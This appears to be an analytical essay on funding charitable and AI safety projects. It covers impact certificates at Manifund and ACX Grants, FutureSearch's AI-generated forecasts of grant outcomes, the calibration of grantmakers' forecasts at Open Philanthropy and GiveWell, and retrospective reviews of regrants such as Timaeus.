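Investors sometimes valued a project correctly but left it without funding. Nobody bought shares in the Base Rate Times, a website that presents prediction markets like a newspaper, because its founder valued it at $20,000. He built it anyway, and Alexander's team valued it at $6,000. Anyone who had paid the founder's price would have lost money, but an ordinary grant of a few thousand dollars would have worked well.

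Alexander found it "pretty damning" that he and Chen disagreed with many of the investors' choices. The Polymarket project attracted the most money, but the judges could not see why it was needed. A reader suggested that funders should publish a short first impression of each proposal, so investors could concentrate on predicting results. Alexander answered that certificates were meant to save grantmakers' time, and that commenting on the 500 or so applications in a normal ACX round would take longer than judging them. Another reader pointed out that without such comments, investors want extra profit for the risk of misjudging a funder's taste, so the funder ends up paying for information it already had. With many funders, differences in taste would partly cancel out and investors could demand less.

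Alexander gave the round 4 out of 10 and Chen gave it 6. For early-stage projects, Chen now leaned towards an organisation that selects them carefully, as the start-up accelerator Y Combinator does.

### Monthly valuations in the Manifold Community Fund

One founder in the 2023 round admitted that he had delivered none of what he promised, and partly blamed the lack of early feedback. The next round, from November 2023 to February 2024, had more frequent evaluations. Manifold offered prizes for work that helped its own site or forecasting in general. It announced a budget of $30,000 and paid $16,000 to 12 projects. Once a month, its evaluators valued each project and offered to buy the certificates at that price. Under the Manifund rules, investors could accept or wait for a better offer.

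Nobody accepted an offer before the final month. In its report on the first quarter of 2024, Manifund explains that the evaluators counted only the work done so far, while the certificates' value also included future work. Founders got useful comments, but evaluating took a long time and wasn't much fun, so fewer of Manifold's staff took part each month, and the last evaluation came a month late.

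Manifund also added an automated market maker so that investors could trade without finding a partner. Trading increased, but every project became overpriced. Investors could sell shares they owned, but they could not short a project, which means selling shares one does not own to profit from a fall in price. A skeptic who had never invested therefore could not push the price down. The market maker also needed dollars and shares to start, which inflated the opening valuations.

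Jacob Cohen, a high-school student known on Manifold as Conflux, ran one of the least successful projects. He proposed to make podcasts, write articles or do something else for Manifold from January, and called the list "a five-minute brainstorm". Chen invested a small amount to show support. In December, when Cohen had produced nothing, three of the five valuations were $0 and the others were $420 and $500. Several evaluators wrote that they thought highly of Cohen, and one chose an amount they believed would motivate him more than a larger one. Their valuations apparently reflected trust and encouragement as well as finished work, though under the rules they were supposed to reward only the work.

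In January, Cohen reported that he had made no progress and had never had a clear plan, and all eight valuations were $0. He then wrote an article for Manifold's newsletter about Joe Biden's nomination. The last four valuations ranged from $50 to $500, with a median of $250. Chen's comment was more informative than the number, because Manifold could act on it and Cohen learned from it what to offer next. Chen liked how the article worked prediction markets into a story, wanted to commission more like it, and thought $200–300 was a normal rate.

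The best projects in the round received no investor money at the start. They included new code for Manifold's site and an update to Calibration City, a website that checks how accurate prediction markets are. Manifund concluded that a simple prize would have worked just as well.

### ACX Grants 2024 and the missing evaluation

Alexander gave $1.35 million directly to 33 projects in the 2024 round of ACX Grants and invited the other applicants to look for investors. *Manifund's ACX Grants 2024* lists 53 certificates. Twelve projects reached their minimum funding, raising about $50,000 at a combined valuation of about $200,000. Investors chose from proposals that Alexander had passed over, so most of the obviously good ones had already been funded.

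This time anyone could invest, but investors could only give their payouts to charity, so they could not profit personally. Astral Codex Ten explained at the launch that this avoided the need for a securities licence and let investors deduct the money from their taxes as a donation. The deduction dealt with a complaint from 2023, when a reader with a tax rate of about 50% noted that his money went almost twice as far if he donated it instead of investing.

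Five funders agreed to consider buying certificates in 2025: the next round of ACX Grants and four outside funds, the Effective Altruism Infrastructure Fund, the Animal Welfare Fund, the Long-Term Future Fund, and the Survival and Flourishing Fund. They were to treat a finished project like a new proposal that was certain to succeed. For example, a funder that would have given $10,000 to a project with a 25% chance of success should pay $40,000 if it succeeds. But nobody had to buy, and Alexander said he would not buy a certificate he valued at less than half its starting price. When a reader of Astral Codex Ten asked how much money he had reserved for these payments, he said none, and that successful projects would compete with new applicants for the following year's budget.

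The evaluation was late and may never have happened. In mid-2025, Alexander joked in Astral Codex Ten's *Apply for an ACX Grant 2025* (2025) that he had forgotten about the certificates until Chen reminded him, and he gave investors a form for requesting payment. That autumn, when he announced 42 new grants in Astral Codex Ten's *ACX Grants Results 2025* (2025), he wrote that he hadn't "gotten to the impact certificates yet". No payout seems to have been announced since. Without published valuations, nobody can tell whether the investors picked good projects, and future investors have less reason to believe that retroactive funders will pay.

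### Comments from small investors

Halfway through the 2024 fundraising, Manifund was disappointed by how few people were investing. It recruited 24 micro-regrantors and gave each of them $500 from a donor, Anton Makiievskyi, to spend on certificates. They helped allocate about $17,000 in a round that raised about $50,000. Manifund called the programme a huge success, mainly because the micro-regrantors wrote thoughtful comments on proposals and gave founders detailed feedback. One micro-regrantor's comments impressed Makiievskyi so much that he gave him another $5,000 to allocate. Makiievskyi had learned from the comments whose judgement to trust before any project produced a result, and Manifund needs that kind of information when it sets regrantors' budgets.

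The prices these people paid were less informative. In *Manifund prediction markets but charity*, one buyer reports splitting the $500 into five parts, accidentally donating one of them to a project instead of buying shares, and spending little time on valuations. For the other four projects, the buyer offered slightly more than the founder's minimum, so the bids mostly repeated the founders' own estimates. One offer was $100 at a $16,000 valuation for software about land-use rules in California, a subject the buyer knew nothing about.

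Other micro-regrantors also found the auction and the valuations extremely confusing, and some strongly disliked being asked to seek a profit. Most projects needed more than $500, so investors had to coordinate, and they had little time to do it. The 17 who answered a survey still rated the experience 3.8 out of 5 on average. Manifund could have kept the comments and the small budgets without using certificates.

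### Chen's case for a larger market

By May 2024, Manifund was less excited about certificates. It had struggled to interest investors, and an essay contest with the newsletter ChinaTalk had attracted none. Manifund said it "still [hadn't] found a use case where certs led to better funding decisions".

Looking back in 2026, Chen wrote that the plan to prove the idea through small tests had failed. A small market needs most of the same machinery as a large one, and people with the judgement of a good start-up investor are scarce. In the 2023 round, for example, five judges made 90 valuations of 18 projects to distribute about $31,000, or roughly $350 of funding per valuation. Chen hopes that language models will make it cheaper to price unusual projects.

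He still considers impact markets the best system known for coordinating philanthropy at scale. He points to the technology industry, where markets coordinate trillions of dollars and tens of thousands of people, and he expects AI wealth to bring far more money into charity. A larger market would spread the fixed costs, and more funders would make investors less dependent on one person's taste. But a charity's certificate is worth only what a later funder chooses to pay, whereas a technology company's shares have value because the company can earn money from customers. A larger impact market would therefore need funders to commit money in advance, and the 2024 round had no such commitments.

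Chen suggests that many founders could avoid the problem by starting companies instead of charities. Small funders could buy ordinary shares, and large ones could pay for good work through prizes or purchases, all under existing laws and customs. Alexander similarly planned in 2025 to make some ACX grants in exchange for a claim on future shares, because a few earlier grantees had become valuable companies. Because charities do much of the work on AI safety, Chen also wants to demonstrate impact markets with imaginary dollars. Manifund would publish spreadsheets estimating how much good different funders achieve, and hopes donors will trust its estimates enough to follow them.

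## Forecasts and reviews of grants without traders

Without a market, a funder can ask an AI system or its own staff for a probability for a grant. It can also wait and review what the grant achieved. AI forecasts are the cheapest option, but only staff forecasts have a track record that anyone can score.

### FutureSearch's AI forecasts

In July 2026, FutureSearch, a company that sells AI forecasts, collected 18 funding proposals for AI safety projects from the funding sites Manifund and grantmaking.ai, and from elsewhere. Nobody seems to have commissioned the work. FutureSearch's *Forecasting the outcomes of philanthropic grants* presents the work as a case study of the company's tool, and *Using forecasts to inform donation decisions*, also from FutureSearch, discloses that its author works there.

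For each project, the tool forecast the chance of one outcome by the end of 2028 if a donor gave nothing, part of the missing money, or all of it. The 54 forecasts cost $57 in total. The tool ran an average of 78 searches per proposal. These are seven of the results:

| Project | Outcome by the end of 2028 | Full amount | Chance at $0 | Partial | Full |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ControlAI | 250 parliamentarians sign its campaign statements | $1m | 39% | 54% | 70% |
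| Tarbell Center | Two official proceedings cite journalism it supported | $171,000 | 78% | 79% | 81% |
| Timaeus | Two outside safety groups use or extend its methods | $589,000 | 46% | 47% | 49% |
| Transluce | Two AI labs or government institutes document using its tools | $1.96m | 21% | 25% | 31% |
| AI Safety Camp | Recognised safety groups adopt two camp projects | $50,000 | 16% | 20% | 26% |
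| Forethought | Two official policy documents cite its new research | $2.9m | 12% | 15% | 21% |
| PauseAI US | Ten members of Congress sign its public letter | $450,000 | 7% | 10% | 15% |

The difference between the columns is what Young wanted from conditional markets. It has the same problem, because conditional odds reflect what a decision reveals as well as what it causes. In an extreme example from FutureSearch's *Introducing Decision Forecasts*, Anthropic's model Claude Opus 5 put the chance of a billion-dollar AI disaster at 62% if the US legislates a pause in AI training and 8% if it does not, because Congress would probably pass such a law only after a shock. FutureSearch therefore instructs its forecaster to imagine advising someone about to make the decision. The forecaster must also account for other people's reactions, such as funders adding money to a project that has just won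 public support.

FutureSearch thinks this approach works when one person decides, supplies the relevant facts, decides soon and cannot easily reverse the choice. Most grants nearly meet these conditions. However, according to FutureSearch's *Forecast a Decision*, the published run included no facts about the donor. Such facts can matter, since an anonymous gift sends no signal to other funders. The evidence that the instructions work is also thin, because it comes from FutureSearch's own reading of the forecaster's explanations, which it found as good as a human adviser's.

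The three funding levels do help a donor. ControlAI gains 15 points from the first $250,000 and only 16 from the next $750,000. AI Safety Camp gains 10 points for $50,000, which is more than six times ControlAI's gain per dollar over the full $1 million. But a donor still has to decide how many signatures are worth one adopted camp project, and FutureSearch warns readers not to treat its table as a ranking of merit.

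The Timaeus forecast shows why a donor should read the explanations too. Timaeus studied how structure forms inside neural networks during training. In its 2024 Manifund proposal, *Addressing Immediate AI Safety Concerns through DevInterp*, it sought money to extend its runway from six months to about a year. By July 2026 it had merged into Resolution, a new nonprofit with a $160 million grant. The proposal passed FutureSearch's check because it was still open on the site. The forecaster then found the merger and, in the rationale FutureSearch published, identified it as the most important fact for a donor. The table shows only a gain of 3 points. Tarbell also gains 3 points, but because it is already likely to succeed without the donation.

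### Criteria that are too strict

It was hard to say whether the Seattle voting campaign had succeeded. FutureSearch wanted one question that would fit most projects, so it asked whether a named outsider would take a costly, publicly documented action based on the project's new work. Unlike the Seattle campaign's success, this should be fairly easy to judge in 2028, but the criteria miss much of what some of these projects are for.

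AI Safety Camp is a remote programme where newcomers work on research and policy projects with experienced people. It tells donors that it helps participants find jobs, start organisations and produce new research, often far from the field's usual hubs. FutureSearch counted only outside groups that substantially build on or fund a camp project. It excluded hiring, so five participants recruited by an AI lab because of their camp projects would not count. The 16% baseline is therefore weak evidence of whether the camp does its job. The number of participants working in AI safety a year later would be a better measure, though donors couldn't use it to compare the camp with Transluce.

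Transluce makes tools for examining how AI models behave. FutureSearch believes that many labs already use them privately but rarely name them in published evaluations. It expects a donation to raise the probability mainly by helping Transluce push for more disclosure. The forecast is therefore largely about what labs will publish, so a lab could depend on the tools every day without affecting the result.

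Forethought, which studies the transition to superintelligent AI, has one of the lowest baselines in the table, because governments and labs seldom formally credit outside research. Yet according to Manifund's *Where regrantors give*, it received $365,000 from five regrantors, more than any other project in the 2025 programme. One of the regrantors, Ethan Perez, wrote that Forethought's work had been among the biggest influences on his safety research. That influence would count only if it led to a citation in an official document.

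PauseAI US faces a similar restriction. Ten members of Congress must sign the same letter, so signatures on a letter, a bill and a public statement cannot be combined to reach ten. FutureSearch left out projects that could not fit its question, such as the community space Mox.

### What anyone can check in 2028

Nobody can score these forecasts yet. FutureSearch says its forecaster has beaten leading AI agents on thousands of other questions. That is some reason to trust it, but those questions may not resemble grants.

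Even in 2028, a donor will see each project at only one level of funding. If ControlAI receives the full $1 million and reaches 250 signatures, that will be evidence about the 70% forecast, but nobody will know whether it would have reached them with no donation. The forecast 31-point gain from funding, which is the number a donor most needs, therefore cannot be checked on that project. Across all 18 projects, the forecasts add up to about 5.9 successes if none receives a donation and 8.5 if all are fully funded. If the projects succeed independently, the actual number of successes without donations would typically differ from 5.9 by about 1.8 through chance alone, so even the total would be weak evidence about the effect of money.

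FutureSearch also ran Claude Code, an AI agent from Anthropic, on three of the proposals. For the GPAI Policy Lab, which wants to prove facts about how AI models were trained, Claude's baseline was 28% and FutureSearch's was 11%. Claude found that the lab's chief executive was an expert on the EU's scientific panel for AI, which FutureSearch missed. The 17-point gap between the baselines is larger than the 16 points FutureSearch expected full funding to add. FutureSearch was more careful on ControlAI, where it counted only sitting members listed by name, while Claude relied on the campaign's own count of supporters and gave a baseline of 55%.

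The research may be worth buying at about $3 per proposal, even if the probabilities are poor. It seems to work best as an addition to personal judgement. When grantmaking.ai gave $50,000 through Manifund to a project on taxing AI use, another of the 18, it cited a recommendation from the regrantor Gavin Leech.

### Grantmakers' forecasts

Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, began asking its own staff for predictions years earlier. Its grant write-ups had an optional section for predictions and typically contained three to eight of them. Some were about the grantee, such as a 70% chance that it would have staff in at least two European countries besides the UK. Others were about the funder, such as an 80% chance that Open Philanthropy would want to renew the grant.

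Prieto's 2022 figures show why the staff's Brier score of 0.217 was only modestly better than the 0.25 from saying 50% every time. The score breaks down into three parts:

BS = calibration error − discrimination + b(1 − b)

Discrimination measures how much the success rate differs between events that forecasters call likely and events they call unlikely. The base rate b was 51%, so the last term is 0.250. Prieto gives a discrimination of 0.037, which leaves a calibration error of about 0.004. A forecaster who always knew the answer would have a discrimination of 0.250, so the staff's discrimination was about 15% of the maximum.

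Staff predictions were worst calibrated at the highest confidence levels. Only slightly more than half of those made with over 90% confidence came true, though there were just eight such predictions. Predictions averaging 6% came true 12% of the time. A reader commenting on Open Philanthropy's study argued that small errors in the same direction at both ends of the scale added up to overconfidence. Prieto's further checks gave this some support.

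Another 487 predictions were overdue for scoring, mostly because staff waited to score them until the grant came up for renewal. Grants that a funder considers renewing are unlikely to be typical, so the missing scores could change the results.

Coefficient Giving says its grantmakers still often make such predictions, although its fund for forecasting projects closed in March 2026. GiveWell's newer figures look similar. Among its resolved forecasts from 2021 to 2023, events it considered unlikely happened slightly more often than forecast, and those it considered likely slightly less often. In the 10–20% group, for example, the average forecast was 17%, but 25% of the events happened.

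GiveWell learned more from the forecasts it could not score than from the ones it scored. In January 2022, it gave a 60% chance that chlorine dispensers for drinking water would meet a cost-effectiveness target in its April 2023 estimate, but it then had too little new data to make that estimate. GiveWell's *Looking Back to Give Better* reports that a later review found only about a third as many people using the dispensers as GiveWell had expected, and that GiveWell did not renew the funding. The gap first came to light through a separate study in Kenya, as the grantee's own monitoring had shown much higher use. Even with many traders, a market that relied on the grantee's figures would have resolved wrongly.

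### How slowly a funder learns calibration

Suppose a funder makes 20 independent grants and gives each a 70% chance of success. If the forecasts are right, 14 should succeed on average, but the observed success rate has a standard error of

√(0.7 × 0.3 / 20) ≈ 0.10

or about 10 percentage points. Anything from 10 to 18 successes is compatible with good calibration. A funder whose grants really succeed only 55% of the time would usually land in that range too. To halve the standard error, it would need four times as many grants, and would then have to wait for 80 results.

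This is a serious problem for Manifund, which wants to give larger budgets to regrantors who perform well. By mid-2026, 22 regrantors had made 331 grants, an average of about 15 each. Several regrantors often back the same project, so their results are not independent. Asking more questions about each grant helps less than it seems to, because a grantee that fails to hire anyone will probably miss its other targets too.

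Very large errors show up with fewer predictions. If eight predictions each have a 90% chance of coming true, five or fewer will come true only about 4% of the time. So Open Philanthropy had reason to worry about its most confident predictions even though there were so few of them.

### Manifund's reviews of its own grants

Richardson reviewed six grants for Manifund in *What makes a good "regrant"?* (2025) and called the result "low-confidence, hot takes". Richardson's three favourites were $143,200 to the team that became Timaeus, $37,000 to the newsletter ChinaTalk, and $9,000 to Gavin Leech for an overview of AI safety research. The three grants Richardson considered less suitable were $200,000 to the research group Epoch AI for a confidential benchmark, $250,000 to a publication run by the Center for AI Safety, and $100,000 to SaferAI, which works on risk management.

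These verdicts were mostly about the decisions, since some of the results did not exist yet. The publication, for example, had launched two weeks before the review. Richardson objected that Dan Hendrycks, who made the grant, also led the organisation that received it, so a donor who wanted to support his work could have given to the organisation directly. Chen added that none of the three was necessarily a bad grant, but he thought they were a poor use of regranting because the recipients were already established and had other funders.

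Hendrycks disputed the choice of his grant as an example, and Adam Gleave, who had funded SaferAI, still supported it. Neel Nanda, who had helped fund Leech's overview, was less convinced than Richardson that it had been a good grant. Forecasting scores would not have settled these disputes, but a regrantor could act on the reasons people gave. Chen used those reasons to draw up a list of warning signs, including large grants to established organisations by a single, very busy regrantor.

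### Did one grant repay the whole programme?

Manifund's *When you donate can matter more than where* (2026) makes a much stronger claim about Timaeus, treating it as if it were a start-up whose early donors owned shares. Timaeus raised $599,700 in 2023, of which $143,000 came from regrantors. In 2026 Resolution received $160 million, and Manifund credits 20% of that, or $32 million, to Timaeus. That is 53 times what Timaeus raised in 2023, so the regrantors' $143,000 stake would be worth $7.6 million, more than the $5.2 million Manifund had spent on regranting in total.

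Manifund calls 20% conservative, since about half of Resolution's founding team came from Timaeus. It also states two assumptions: that all donations in a year form one funding round, and that each year's donors buy the same share of the organisation. But in a start-up, later investors dilute the earlier ones, and the sum leaves this out. The result is sensitive to such choices:

| Assumption changed | Value of the $143,000 |
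|---|---|
| None | $7.6m |
| Count only the unconditional part of Resolution's grant | $5.15m |
| Credit Timaeus with 10% instead of 20% | $3.8m |
| New donors take 20% of the organisation in each of 2024, 2025 and 2026 | $3.9m |

The second row is there because only $108 million of the grant is certain, according to Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving*. The other $52 million depends on Resolution's hiring and computing needs. Using $108 million instead of $160 million, with no other change, brings the programme to slightly below break-even.

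A more basic objection is that the sum measures money raised, and the $160 million is for research that Resolution has yet to do. As with impact certificates, success is measured by a later funder's opinion. Richardson had also written in 2025 that Timaeus would probably have received its other funding anyway, and that Manifund's grant let it start several months sooner. Timaeus's founder, Jesse Hoogland, gave the grant more credit and was "pretty sure" that it had helped to win over later funders. On either account, the grant deserves only part of the credit for what followed.

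Timaeus was also the most spectacular of the 201 projects that regrantors had backed. In a later fundraising post, Manifund argued that "looking at a few successes can prove the value of our program", because a few hits produce most of the value of this kind of giving. The arithmetic works if the hit was worth more than the whole budget and no other grant did great harm. Richardson worried that Epoch's benchmark might speed up dangerous AI progress, so harm is at least possible.

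The success of Timaeus does not show that regrantors are good at choosing grants. If every early AI safety project had a 1% chance of a success that large, picking 201 at random would give an 87% chance of at least one. To assess the regrantors' judgement, Manifund would need to review grants that it selected before knowing their outcomes, and compare them with similar projects that regrantors rejected.

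### Forecasting the size of a success

Yes-or-no forecasts, like the yes-or-no markets that Chen doubted, don't distinguish large successes from small ones. For example, one regrantor might make 20 grants, of which 14 succeed and produce $100,000 of value each. Another might also make 20 grants, of which four succeed, three producing $100,000 each and one producing $10 million. The first regrantor has a success rate of 70% and has produced $1.4 million of value, while the second has a rate of 20% and has produced $10.3 million. A funder who rewarded success rates would give the first regrantor the larger budget, even though the second produced more value.

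The original Timaeus proposal has the same problem. The team promised Manifund donors "a clear idea of whether developmental interpretability has legs". A market on that promise could have resolved YES even if the answer was discouraging, and its price could not have measured how much a promising answer might be worth.

Forecasting the size of a grant's effect can give a funder more feedback than forecasting only whether the grant will succeed. GiveWell's *What We've Learned from Our First Lookbacks* (2025) estimates that a $17 million grant for cash incentives to vaccinate children in Nigeria averted 7,900 deaths, compared with a forecast of 4,300. For a vitamin A programme in the same country, the forecast was 2,200 and the later estimate was 450. Both would have counted as successes on the question "Will this grant avert at least 400 deaths?", but GiveWell had been too pessimistic about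 the first by a factor of almost two and too optimistic about the second by a factor of five. GiveWell traced these errors to several causes. The vaccination incentives cost about $20 per child instead of $40, while fewer Nigerian children lacked vitamin A than GiveWell had assumed, and more would have received supplements anyway.

Even these results are estimates. Within two weeks of publishing, GiveWell found an error that had made it underestimate the deaths averted by its vaccination grants by almost half. AI safety funders have a harder task because they have no agreed unit like deaths averted. They could still forecast quantities that matter to a particular project. FutureSearch's tool can predict numbers as well as probabilities, and in its explanation for ControlAI it estimated that $250,000 would bring in 25 to 45 extra signatures. But its table shows only the chance of reaching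 250 signatures, so 249 would count as a failure.

For projects like Timaeus, a funder would need the probability of several sizes of success. Suppose a project has a 25% chance of producing $100,000 of value, a 4% chance of $1 million and a 1% chance of $20 million, and otherwise produces nothing. Its expected value is

0.25 × $100,000 + 0.04 × $1m + 0.01 × $20m = $265,000

Three-quarters of this value comes from the 1% chance of the largest success. If the true chance is 0.5%, the project is worth $100,000 less, but a funder would struggle to discover the mistake. Among 201 such projects, the chance of seeing no success of that size is 13% if the true chance is 1% and 37% if it is 0.5%. Even a programme as large as Manifund's produces too few results to test forecasts of the outcomes that matter most, so a funder would have to judge those forecasts mainly by their reasoning.
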